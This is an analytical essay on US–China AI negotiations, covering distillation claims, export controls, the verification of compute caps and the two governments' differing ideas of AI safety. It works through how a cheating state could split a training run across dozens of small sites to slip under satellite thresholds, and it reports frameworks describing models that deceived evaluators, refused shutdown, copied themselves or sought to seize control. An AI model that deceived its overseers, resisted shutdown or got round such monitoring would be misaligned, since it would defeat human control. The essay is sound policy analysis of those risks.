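American labs, including OpenAI and Anthropic, also accuse Chinese companies of large-scale distillation of their models, which means sending a stronger model huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Most of the evidence is in the accusing company's own records of who used its service, so outsiders have difficulty judging how much copying contributed to a Chinese model. Companies also commonly distill their own models, and similar answers from two models do not prove that one learned from the other.

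If the accusations are all true, they would give Washington reason to doubt that Beijing would police its companies under an AI agreement. They would not show that the Chinese government breaks its word, because it never promised to enforce the American laws that smugglers broke or the commercial terms of service that distillers broke.

Washington's complaint about rare earths, a group of metals used in electronics and magnets, concerns a promise between the two governments. The Trump administration says Beijing has not eased its export restrictions on these metals as much as it agreed to, according to Jiji Press' *Japan, U.S., Britain, Others to Boost AI Supply Chain Security*. Beijing has eased the restrictions somewhat, so the dispute is about whether it has eased them enough.

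### Beijing's case: controls that keep widening

During the 2015 visit, the United States also repeated its commitment to "encourage and facilitate" exports of commercial high technology to civilian users in China, as both the Chinese outcome list and The White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015) on economic relations record. On 7 October 2022, the Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. It tightened the rules in October 2023 to cover weaker chips, more types of equipment and more countries through which goods might reach China. The official reason, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, was to slow China's military modernisation.

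The promise covered civilian use and the controls were aimed at military use, so the two positions are compatible in principle. But a chip that trains a chatbot can also train a military system, so Washington restricted both uses.

Chinese officials also complain about the timing of American measures. In May 2025 the two countries held trade talks in Geneva, separate from the AI talks there a year earlier. That month the US Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world violated US export controls. It later softened the wording, but China's Commerce Ministry said the warning had seriously undermined the consensus reached at the talks (Global Times' *China urges US to correct Huawei chip curbs* (2025)). The ministry also accused Washington of abusing export controls to "restrain and suppress China" (Shine's *China calls US attempt to ban Chinese chips 'unilateral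 bullying and protectionism'*).

A second dispute that year ended better for Beijing. On 29 September 2025, a new rule extended American restrictions to any company at least half owned by blacklisted firms. After further trade talks, the Commerce Department suspended the rule until 10 November 2026, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (2025). Washington was evidently willing to give up a control in negotiations, but only for a year.

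The newest controls came out on 16 November 2026, as Trump began his trip to meet Xi in Shenzhen. They took effect on 19 November, the day of the summit (Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). Suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will give a company headquartered in China more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", roughly the output of 750 Nvidia H100 chips (National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). The rule also covers chips already installed in a data centre if the operator later starts renting them to such a company. Bessent's Treasury Department helped to write the rule (Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

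China's Commerce Ministry replied the next day that the US measures departed from the "important consensus reached by the two heads of state" and promised countermeasures if Washington persisted (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*). The Foreign Ministry called the US measures economic coercion. Neither ministry's statement identified which understanding the measures had broken. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* suggested that the dispute might affect the coming AI dialogue.

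Many in China see all this as containment, an effort to hold back the country as a whole, not only its armed forces. The evidence for that view has grown. The November rule applies to any company headquartered in China, whatever its business, and Bessent has said openly that American labs should keep a substantial lead. However, the Commerce Department will consider licence applications case by case, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), and it still allows some sales. Bessent said that Chinese buyers could get licences for Nvidia's H200, a second-tier AI chip, but were ordering few of them, The Straits Times reported. He attributed this to China's efforts to build its own chips, but buyers would also order few if they expected Washington to change the rules again.

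The timing of the rule may have had little to do with the summit. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department was scrambling to look tough after accusations that it had ignored smuggling, although it noted that Trump often takes punitive technology measures before such meetings. In Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*, Chen Hong of East China Normal University likewise blamed domestic pressure and rivalry between departments. For Beijing, this is hardly more reassuring than a deliberate slight, because even a sincere president cannot promise much about export controls if American politics can produce new ones at any moment.

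The day before the rule came out, the State Department announced the San Francisco Declaration, in which the United States and nine partners agreed to protect AI supply chains. The signatories, including Japan, South Korea, India and the United Arab Emirates, pledged to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. They belong to Pax Silica, an American-led group. When the group began in December 2025, Washington said it did not mean to isolate any country. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning answered that China opposed closed and exclusive groupings in AI (VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026)). Jiji Press reported that observers saw the declaration as a message to China.

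Beijing also has reason to wonder whether an American promise will outlast the president who makes it. The 2015 outcome list included joint support for the climate conference in Paris later that year. The United States left the resulting Paris Agreement under Trump, rejoined under Joe Biden and began to leave again when Trump returned to office. In 2018 it left the Iran nuclear agreement, to which China was a party. It is not clear how much these withdrawals matter to Beijing, since the Chinese ministries' complaints in November 2026 were about chips.

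### Which AI commitments depend on trust

The two governments have reached agreements throughout this period despite their distrust. They reached the hacking understanding while Obama was threatening sanctions. They have kept a trade truce since 2025, although Washington accuses Beijing of not honouring it. A tariff truce requires little trust because each side can see the other's tariffs and restore its own within days.

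An agreement requires more trust when a side is more tempted to cheat and when cheating could do more damage before the other side responds. AI commitments differ greatly in both respects.

| Commitment | What a government could gain by breaking it | What the other side would lose | Need for trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attend regular talks | Almost nothing | Some time | Very low |
| Exchange testing methods | It keeps its best methods to itself | Little, since it can hold back too | Low |
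| Report serious incidents | It avoids embarrassment and hides what a model can do | An early warning | Moderate |
| Keep humans in major military decisions | Speed in a war | Possibly a battle | High |
| Cap the computing power used in training | A stronger model | A lead that may be hard to recover | High, unless inspectors can check |

Distrust is therefore a good explanation for why there is no cap on training. It also casts doubt on the Shenzhen understanding about military decisions. Bessent argued that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition", which may be right in peacetime, because keeping a human involved is little disadvantage then. But in a war, a commander who thinks the enemy has automated its decisions would have a strong reason to do the same.

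Distrust explains much less of the incident channel's vagueness. A government that expected the other to stay silent would want a precise list of events to report, so that it could prove a breach. The vagueness makes more sense if each government expects to want to stay silent itself at times, or if officials have not finished the work. In mid-November the channel was still not operating, and officials relied on direct contact with one another, according to people who spoke to Reuters.

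Smaller steps offer one way around the problem. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told The Straits Times that the two sides might start with something relatively easy, such as farm trade, to show results and build trust. Applied to AI, Fearon's point about small transfers could mean that Washington licenses chips in batches and stops if Beijing breaks its side of the bargain. That would protect the United States against cheating. But Beijing already complains that Washington can cut off the supply at any time, and Chinese companies would still have good reason to build their own chips.

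## What can and cannot be verified in an AI agreement

Governments that distrust each other can still accept a limit if each can check that the other is keeping to it. Researchers who study verification often see it as the deepest obstacle to an AI agreement, because fear and distrust would matter less if cheating were sure to be detected. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at Oxford, puts verification "at the heart" of the problem. It says an ideal scheme would show one government that another was following the rules while both kept their most important secrets.

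### Why a state may refuse inspectors when it has nothing to hide

A state could prove it is not cheating by letting the other side inspect what it is doing. With enough monitoring, each side would spot any violation at once and respond, so neither would need to trust the other. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) asks why states seldom do this.

Monitoring an arms agreement involves a transparency–security trade-off. It has to reveal enough to make cheating risky, but not so much else that the monitoring state gains a large military advantage. For example, inspectors who confirm that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. If any access wide enough to catch cheating also exposes too much, no deal is possible, even one that would leave both states better off.

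Suppose, for illustration, that an agreement is worth 3 to a state, that the state would lose 8 if the other side caught it cheating, and that it can offer three levels of access.

| Access | Chance of catching a cheat | Cheating is deterred if it gains less than | Cost of exposed secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and spies only | 20% | 1.6 | 0 |
| Limited inspections | 50% | 4 | 1 |
| Inspectors anywhere, at any time | 90% | 7.2 | 5 |

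If the state would gain 3 units from cheating, limited inspections are enough to deter it, and it loses less from them than it gains from the agreement. If it would gain 5, only unrestricted inspections would deter it, and it would lose more from those than it gains from the agreement. It would then refuse them even if it fully intended to comply.

Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq's obstruction of inspections after the 1991 Gulf War was hard to interpret. Saddam Hussein obstructed inspections of his palaces and of the office that had concealed his weapons programmes, and senior American officials took this as evidence that he was hiding weapons. But the same office also handled his personal security, the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. If Beijing refused to admit inspectors to a data centre, Washington would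 face the same difficulty.

States have sometimes avoided the trade-off. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s limited battleships without inspections, because battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and spies could count them. Limits on armies and air forces would have required inspections, which Britain resisted, partly because its navy did not want others to see how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

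In the 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, then concluded that it could not accept them itself. The treaty signed in 1987 allowed narrower inspections. At one missile factory, inspectors could use a sensor to check whether a missile leaving the gate was a banned type without learning the details of the permitted ones. Much of the research on AI verification aims to find a similar way to check compliance without revealing the details of permitted work.

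### Why AI is harder to inspect than missiles

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) compared 24 technologies to find where the trade-off is worst. They looked at how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use, and at how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Wide use matters because inspectors see a great deal that the agreement doesn't cover.

Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, since the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. But the technology has few uses, so a country can admit inspectors without exposing the rest of its armed forces. Vaynman and Volpe argue that a technology falls into a "dead zone" for arms control when its civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart and it is also widely used. They place five technologies there: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern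 biotechnology and space technology since 1970. Countries reached almost no arms control agreements on these. The exception, the Biological Weapons Convention, had major verification problems.

Technology with both peaceful and military uses complicated the US–Soviet talks on anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also dock to sabotage it. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to put the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons, and the Americans struggled to find a way to prove it was harmless.

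Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone too. The difference between a military and a civilian system may lie deep in its code, and a government that shows the code may reveal details of other weapons or commercial products.

The case that an AI agreement cannot be verified is strongest for a ban on military AI, because inspectors would have to tell military uses from civilian ones. A cap on computing power could apply to every training run regardless of purpose, so inspectors would only have to measure the size of each run, but it would also limit commercial AI. Inspections could still expose sensitive information, because a large data centre may hold a company's best models, its customers' data and government work.

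### A training run in one place and in thirty

Suppose the two governments agreed to ban any training run of 10^27 FLOP or more, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. A chip that can perform 10^15 operations a second, used at 40 per cent of that rate, completes about 3.5 × 10^21 operations in 100 days. A run at the 10^27 threshold would therefore need about 290,000 such chips for 100 days. At 1.4 kilowatts a chip, including cooling and other equipment, they would draw roughly 400 megawatts.

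A government that wanted to cheat could split the training run across 30 sites, each with nearly 10,000 chips and a power demand of about 13 MW.

| Method | One site of 400 MW | Thirty sites of about 13 MW | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | Easy to find | Probably visible, but near the limit | What the chips are computing |
| Power data | Demand stands out | Demand resembles that of ordinary industry | Private generators and falsified records |
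| Chip records | One enormous buyer stands out | Many smaller buyers | Smuggled chips and untraced older ones |
| Inspectors | Can count chips and examine logs | Can do this only at sites they know about | Undeclared sites |
| Devices in or beside the chips | Can check the declared work | Can check it at equipped sites | Chips without the devices |

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellites can reliably detect data centres only above about 10 MW, or some 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Cooling equipment is the main clue that distinguishes a data centre from other large buildings. A project split across 30 sites would still be just above the limit at each one, but with 45 sites, each would need only 9 MW and could escape detection.

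Spreading a training run across many sites also creates risks for the cheating party. The sites have to exchange huge amounts of data during training, and each needs builders, technicians and a power connection. If each of 45 sites had an independent 5 per cent chance of discovery, inspectors would have about a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one. But a 9 MW data centre is not suspicious in itself, so inspectors would still have to get inside and show that it was part of a larger run.

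Chip records are of limited help. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by Epoch AI that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips, so the banned run would use about 1.4 per cent of them. Epoch AI located the buildings holding 15 per cent of these chips and traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without tracing them to a company, and the run would need only about a quarter of those. Epoch AI searched only for large sites and relied on public sources, so intelligence agencies may know considerably more.

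Investigations of individual owners can also be slow. The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, according to the Associated Press, but had not proved its case by November 2026. The rule Washington issued that month requires overseas data centres serving Chinese companies to identify their end users, which should improve records outside China but not inside it.

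New chips are easier to track because very few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC produces almost all the advanced processors, three firms make the memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that governments could track every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored site. Their scheme would also halt production at any factory that inspectors could not track. They assess only whether this is technically possible. The political obstacle is that Beijing would have to accept foreign monitoring of the chip industry it is building to escape American controls.

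### What a count of chips misses

Koopmanschap and Barten find that as better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a dangerous model, hidden sites become impossible to detect well before the other parts of their scheme fail. A tenfold reduction would bring the example run down to 29,000 chips and 40 MW, which a government could hide in five buildings of 8 MW each. An algorithmic improvement may be an idea in a researcher's notebook, which no sensor can detect. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites the view that efficient open-weight models have already made the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP "structurally obsolete".

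Labs also improve a model after its main training, for instance by having it attempt many problems and rewarding the successful attempts. If this later stage used 1 per cent of the computing in the example, it would need about 2,900 chips and 4 MW for 100 days. Much of that time is spent running the model to generate the attempts, which from outside can look like serving customers.

Policing the use of a finished model is even harder, because the same chips can run a chatbot in the morning and a team of hacking agents in the afternoon. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), an early survey of the field, covers unauthorised development but leaves detecting unauthorised use to future work. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues consider only activities that use thousands of chips for several months, and they acknowledge that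 a frontier model might be dangerous even when run on a smaller scale.

Anyone who steals a model's weights can use the model without owning any of the 290,000 chips used to train it. Even perfect verification that a country had trained no large model could therefore fail to reveal that it was using a stolen one.

### How ready the methods are

Baker and colleagues give the fullest account of how the checks could fit together. They describe six layers, each of which could in principle verify compliance by itself:

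1. security features inside the chips, which record what they do
2. network taps, which intercept the data passing between chips
3. sensors outside the chips, which measure things like power use
4. whistleblower programmes
5. interviews with staff
6. national intelligence work.

The last three are closest to ready because they need little new technology, but their effectiveness is uncertain because it depends on how many people know of a violation and how loyal they are. A Chinese engineer who reported a secret state project to foreigners would take an enormous risk, and Baker and colleagues regard protecting whistleblowers from their own governments as an open problem. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, also proposes sting operations against people who trade in banned chips, but says these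 would probably not work against a state.

Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get round the chip features, taps and sensors until researchers make substantial progress. They based this on published work and 18 expert interviews, and their working paper had not been formally peer reviewed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* similarly concludes that the methods most useful for a treaty mostly need more research or remain speculative, while those that governments could deploy today are of limited use.

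Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024). They agree that many of the ideal methods are not yet feasible, but argue that physical inspections of data centres can often replace them if governments have the political will. This is technically plausible, but it requires the kind of access that states have most often refused.

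Some researchers hope to avoid that choice with cryptography. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) proposes roughly the following scheme. While a lab's chips are running, they produce a short code from the data they handle. The code does not reveal the data, but it would no longer match if anyone changed them. Later the lab takes the data to a neutral data centre that both governments guard. A program that both governments have examined confirms that the data match the code, checks them against the agreed rule and reports only the result. According to IAPS, a think tank whose staff contributed to the report, the team deliberately made pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics.

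In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) says a first version of a verification system could use confidential computing, a feature of recent Nvidia chips that keeps data hidden while the chip processes it. Anthropic, Britain's AISI and the non-profit OpenMined have demonstrated a private check of this sort. Harack thinks the approach is probably good enough for commercial models, but would not rely on it against the United States or China. He estimates that a more robust system would take "a few years" of research, engineering and policymaking.

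Researchers have begun to build parts of a verification system. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record a coded fingerprint of all the traffic entering and leaving a data centre, which a lab could later be asked to match with its declared work. The method does not need a processor that both sides trust, but it does not help find undeclared sites.

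Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current sensor to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip. He recorded the current while the chip was idle and while it ran a model, then had software flag anything that differed from those recordings. The software flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second stretches that contained forbidden training, including training that he had disguised in five ways. However, it can miss later training if the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors make the first recordings of permitted work.

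The engineering firm Amodo, which hosted the chip for Kimpson's experiment, is testing network taps on a rack of H200 chips. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* also reports that the start-up Lucid Computing has set up a test site where a government-funded team attacks the checks and publishes the failures. Both firms have an interest in making the field look promising. Success on one rack would also be weak evidence that the checks would work on 290,000 chips controlled by a hostile government, though the failures should be informative.

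### China's questions about the H20 chip

A state may regard an on-chip monitoring device supplied by a rival as a weapon. China's cyberspace regulator raised this concern in July 2025 about the H20, an AI chip that Nvidia sells in China.

In May 2025, members of the US House of Representatives proposed the Chip Security Act, which would make American chipmakers build location checks into export-controlled chips to prevent smuggling (Yicai Global, *Nvidia Says Its Chips Have No Backdoor Security Risks Amid Chinese Concerns*). On 31 July, the Chinese regulator summoned Nvidia to explain the H20's "backdoor" risks and submit documents. The regulator's statement, quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025), referred to the American calls for tracking and to claims by unnamed US experts that Nvidia already had mature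 technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone control them remotely (Tang, 2025, *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor safety risks' in H20 chips*).

The regulator's statement contained no technical evidence of a backdoor. Beijing may also have acted because it wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. But its worry about what such features could do was reasonable. Washington could learn where Chinese data centres are from chips that report their location, and chips that accept remote commands could stop working in a crisis. Four of the eight sets of treaty measures that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include kill switches.

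The proposed law was also a poor model for an agreement, because American officials alone would have designed and enforced the checks. Under a treaty, both governments would have to examine the device, and each would have to receive its reports on the other. American officials would be very unlikely to accept a Chinese-made monitor in a lab they believe protects the country. If a device can also enforce the rules, Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any use of it. External sensors like Kimpson's would make it less important who built the chip, although both governments would still have to trust the sensor's maker.

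American interest in tracking AI chips has continued despite the H20 dispute. Senators have proposed that the Commerce Department track the chips to make sure they do not reach unauthorised places, according to the Associated Press. But a tracking scheme built into American chips would reveal less as Chinese companies turn to domestic ones.

### What the two governments could agree without inspectors

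The main reply to the verification argument is that the governments can do a good deal without verification. The incident warnings and the exchange of testing methods that Bessent has described would need little checking. If one side withheld something, the other would lose some information but would not fall behind.

Each government could partly check some of the other's incident notifications. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's network, the hospital's logs might record the intrusion, and Chinese officials could compare them with Washington's account. They could not do this for a model that escaped its controls inside an American lab but never reached the outside world. A duty to report incidents that cross the border would therefore be easier to verify than a duty to report every serious incident. The two governments could draw up a list of reportable cross-border incidents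 now, without waiting for better sensors.

Tests can be shared on similar terms, because each side can try the other's method on its own models and see whether it works. But Harack points out that a test for knowledge of biological weapons may contain dangerous knowledge, and that a developer who knows a test's exact questions can train a model to pass it. The two sides could exchange methods and keep the questions private.

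The United States and China can offer each other less verification of models still in training. China's regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms behind public AI services, but current rules give no independent evaluator a continuing role inside a lab, the technology analyst Poe Zhao explained in The Indian Express article *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. In the United States, such a role has been proposed but is not in regulation.

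Fear of disclosure hinders even modest exchanges. CBS News reported that after the September summit Donald Trump said he would "rather not integrate" with China on AI because the United States was far ahead, adding, "I'm not looking to open it up". He said this although no one had asked for inspections. Published accounts of the 2026 talks do not describe a proposed cap that failed over inspections, but officials may have avoided suggesting one because it would be hard to verify.

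Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments facing a technology in the dead zone should regulate behaviour rather than capabilities. A rule against attacking hospitals with AI, for example, could be checked without counting chips, because the victims would notice a breach. Other rules on behaviour are harder to check. If a government pledges to keep humans involved in military decisions, an outsider cannot see whether a human approved an attack. Even when a breach is visible, the other government can respond only after the damage is done.

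## What each government means by AI safety

American and Chinese officials both talk about AI safety, but many observers think they mean different problems by it. If so, the two governments could approve the same rule in good faith and still agree on very little about what it covers. Inspectors can't check compliance with a rule without that agreement.

*중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a commentary in South Korea's OhmyNews, argues that Americans see the danger as technology escaping human control, while the Chinese see it as technology escaping the order of the state and society. The Chinese also count American technology controls among the risk factors, according to the commentary. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke similarly argued in The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) that Beijing worries less about rogue machines than about people using AI to tear society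 apart.

This contrast oversimplifies both countries' positions. Some American researchers fear rogue AI, but Donald Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, according to The Straits Times' *China says it ‘respects’ Trump’s ‘super intelligence’ switch from AI*. Chinese regulators have included loss of control in their official list of AI risks since 2024.

### One Chinese word for safety and security

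In English, "safety" usually means protection from accidents and "security" means protection from attackers. Chinese normally uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both. The *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024), China's main official document on AI risks, comes from TC260, a national committee that sets cybersecurity standards. Its official English version translates *anquan* as "safety" in the title but as "security" in the first principle, which calls for equal emphasis on "development and security".

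Chinese regulation uses *anquan*, or "safety", broadly. The Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system. They also include rules to prevent discrimination and promote accurate output. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must pass an *anquan* assessment. Under these rules, a chatbot's criticism of the Communist Party is a safety failure, in addition to the failures an American engineer might expect an assessment to test for, such as helping people make weapons.

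A list by Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, shows how far the idea extends. According to the Hong Kong outlet HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密*, he identified six risks in September 2026:

1. hostile forces using deepfakes and automated accounts to threaten China's political system and ideology
2. more powerful and cheaper cyberattacks
3. leaks of secrets, including by Chinese users who enter sensitive data into foreign AI products
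4. a technological monopoly that lets some countries hold others back
5. disruption of the way the state governs society
6. changes in warfare.

Chen's list of six does not include an AI system escaping human control. Chen runs a security service, so his list reflects his ministry's work as well as the government's priorities.

Chinese officials regard political content and foreign export controls as part of the same subject as biological weapons, so they have reason to raise all three in a negotiation that Americans may expect to be about dangerous models. This difference in scope is a harder problem than translation, which alone is unlikely to have prevented an agreement. Interpreters know that *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security", and negotiators can list the events they want to cover.

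### What the Chinese framework contains

TC260 has published three versions of its framework, one each September since 2024. The first divides risks into those inherent in the technology, such as faulty training data, and those that arise when people use it.

TC260 warned that AI could make it much easier for non-experts to develop and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It advised developers to keep sensitive data on these weapons out of training and to trace how customers use their systems. It also described cyberattacks in which AI finds software flaws, cracks passwords and writes malicious code.

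Loss of control came last on the list, under "ethical risks". TC260 described a future AI that acquires resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and tries to "seize control from humans". The same list included threats to "ideological security" and "cognitive warfare", meaning the use of false or manipulative content to shape what a population believes. TC260 also classed foreign export restrictions as an inherent safety risk, because they can interrupt the supply of chips and software. Yet it told Chinese companies that offer models abroad to comply with export control requirements.

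The second version, from September 2025, went further on extreme risks. TC260 now described an AI making a sudden "leap" in intelligence and then seeking power, and added a principle of preventing loss of control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found new proposals for circuit breakers and "one-click control" in extreme situations. They also found a warning that terrorists could use AI systems to obtain knowledge about weapons, and the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open-weight models. For those models, TC260 recommended only that assessments of how flaws spread from one model to others "should be strengthened".

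China Daily (2025) reported that Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory described the second version's aim as guarding national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity. He apparently saw no need to separate human extinction from threats to the state. An American safety researcher could agree with him about survival but reject much of what Beijing does to maintain social stability.

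TC260 released the third version of its framework on 14 September 2026, ten days before Xi Jinping met Trump in Washington. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reported that it still classifies risks and matches them with technical and administrative responses. According to OhmyNews, the biggest structural change was the addition of separate categories for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, and AI in robots. The framework proposes giving each agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs, and requiring human approval for high-risk actions. It also discusses models that deceived evaluators and refused to shut down. OhmyNews considers the clause on export controls the most notable part, but TC260 had included a similar one in 2024. An appendix on trustworthy AI lists respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides.

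### How the American meaning has changed

In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to report on their safety tests. Its examples of dangerous capabilities were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. The order also dealt with discrimination, privacy and jobs, so the American agenda was wider than extreme risks. The following month the government announced an AI Safety Institute within the Commerce Department to develop tests.

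Part of the first Chinese framework closely follows the wording of Biden's executive order. The order refers to non-experts who "design, synthesize, acquire, or use" weapons, and TC260's English version has "design, synthesize, acquire, and use". Both then describe the automated discovery and exploitation of software flaws against a wide range of targets. Whoever drafted the Chinese passage had probably read the American one. The two governments were describing nearly the same danger in 2024 when they wrote about weapons and cyberattacks.

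Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. In June his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and complained that officials had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security. The new name dropped "safety", but much of the testing continued. Lutnick told CAISI to concentrate on demonstrable risks and gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples, but not AI that evades human control. CAISI also had to look for backdoors and foreign influence in rival countries' models and help protect American companies from burdensome foreign regulation.

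The American meaning of AI safety thus moved towards security and competition, and came to include some concern about political content. When CAISI tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025, it measured how often they repeated Communist Party narratives. The test reflects a worry in Washington similar to Chen's about foreign AI spreading political falsehoods in China. CAISI publishes its findings, while Chinese regulators can forbid the content.

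In 2026 the US administration rejected "overly burdensome regulation" and offered developers of the most advanced models a voluntary framework, according to ITWeb's *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time*. It has still taken up some risks of autonomous systems. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reported that American officials proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security before the September summit. White House science and technology director Michael Kratsios said that the resulting dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Beijing wants the United Nations to have the main role in global AI governance, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026).

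### Where the two lists overlap

The table compares official positions. "Overlap" means that both governments recognise the same danger, even if they disagree on what to do about it.

| Risk | China | United States | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | In the framework since 2024, and more prominent since 2025 | In Biden's order; absent from the examples given to CAISI in 2025 | Partial |
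| Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons | The framework advises developers to exclude sensitive training data | CAISI tests for biological and chemical risks | Strong |
| Cyberattack | The framework covers it; Chen singles out American models | CAISI tests for it, including in Chinese models | Strong, but each suspects the other |
| Political content | Binding rules forbid many kinds | No general ban; CAISI measures party narratives in Chinese models | Weak |
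| Unequal access to technology | Foreign export restrictions are a safety risk | Export controls protect national security | None: each side's remedy is the other's complaint |
| Military use | Chen lists it as a risk; diplomats urge caution | Bessent says humans must take part in major decisions | Partial, with no joint text in 2026 |

These differences could affect the incident channel. If an American AI agent hacked a Chinese hospital, both governments would recognise it as a safety incident. But if people used an American chatbot to spread false reports that a Chinese leader had died, Beijing could see an attack on its political security, while Washington would probably see speech that it should not restrict. If Washington cut off a Chinese company's access to rented chips, that would be a supply risk under the Chinese framework, but no American official would expect a call about it on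 an emergency line.

The two governments mean different things by AI safety, which helps explain why they have not published a definition of a serious incident. Fear of losing ground and distrust explain this less well. A broad definition could let Beijing use the channel to complain about speech or export controls. A narrow one, limited to autonomous systems and weapons, would leave out some of the dangers that Chen considers most serious. But the meaning of *anquan* did not prevent the two sides from listing the cases that both recognise, such as the hospital break-in.

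Differing definitions of AI safety explain the lack of commitments least well in the case of biological weapons. Officials in both capitals have described the danger in almost the same words, yet neither government has promised the other any restraint, so something besides definitions must be preventing an agreement.

Unequal access, the table row on which the two sides' interests conflict, is a different kind of problem. Bessent has said that America's biggest AI risk is China getting ahead, and Chen lists a foreign technological monopoly as a risk to China. A clearer definition would not help, because each man already understands the other's position well enough and each country sees the other's advantage as a danger it wants to remove.

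### "AI" and "super intelligence"

On 22 September 2026, the week Xi arrived in Washington, Trump announced that his administration would call AI "super intelligence", or SI, in official communications. He said the new term better reflected the technology's "promise, potential and rapidly-advancing capabilities", ITWeb reported.

After their talks, Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the name. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use it, but China's list of the summit's results still used "AI".

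The Chinese Foreign Ministry said on 26 September that it respected the American wording, that AI was still advancing, and that the parties could discuss the matter further "to seek consensus", according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). Seeking consensus implies that the governments had not yet reached one, so the ministry politely avoided confirming the American account without embarrassing Trump by denying it.

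The disagreement has done little harm so far, but it could matter more in a binding agreement. If the two governments promised to keep "SI" out of nuclear command, an American lawyer could read the promise as covering every kind of AI, while a Chinese lawyer using researchers' usual meaning of the term could argue that it covered no existing system. The drafters could solve this by defining the term in one sentence, if both governments approved it.

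### How far the meanings have converged

Brian Tse, who runs the safety research group Concordia AI, said that "Chinese and American experts largely agree on AI risks" but differ in how they frame and rank them, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Scientists from both countries have signed joint statements on these risks. In Beijing in March 2024, a group including Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University and the Canadian researcher Yoshua Bengio proposed red lines against AI that copies or improves itself without human approval, seeks power, helps build weapons of mass destruction, carries out serious cyberattacks or deceives its developers. International research on these problems has continued, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* has a section on assessing the risk of losing control.

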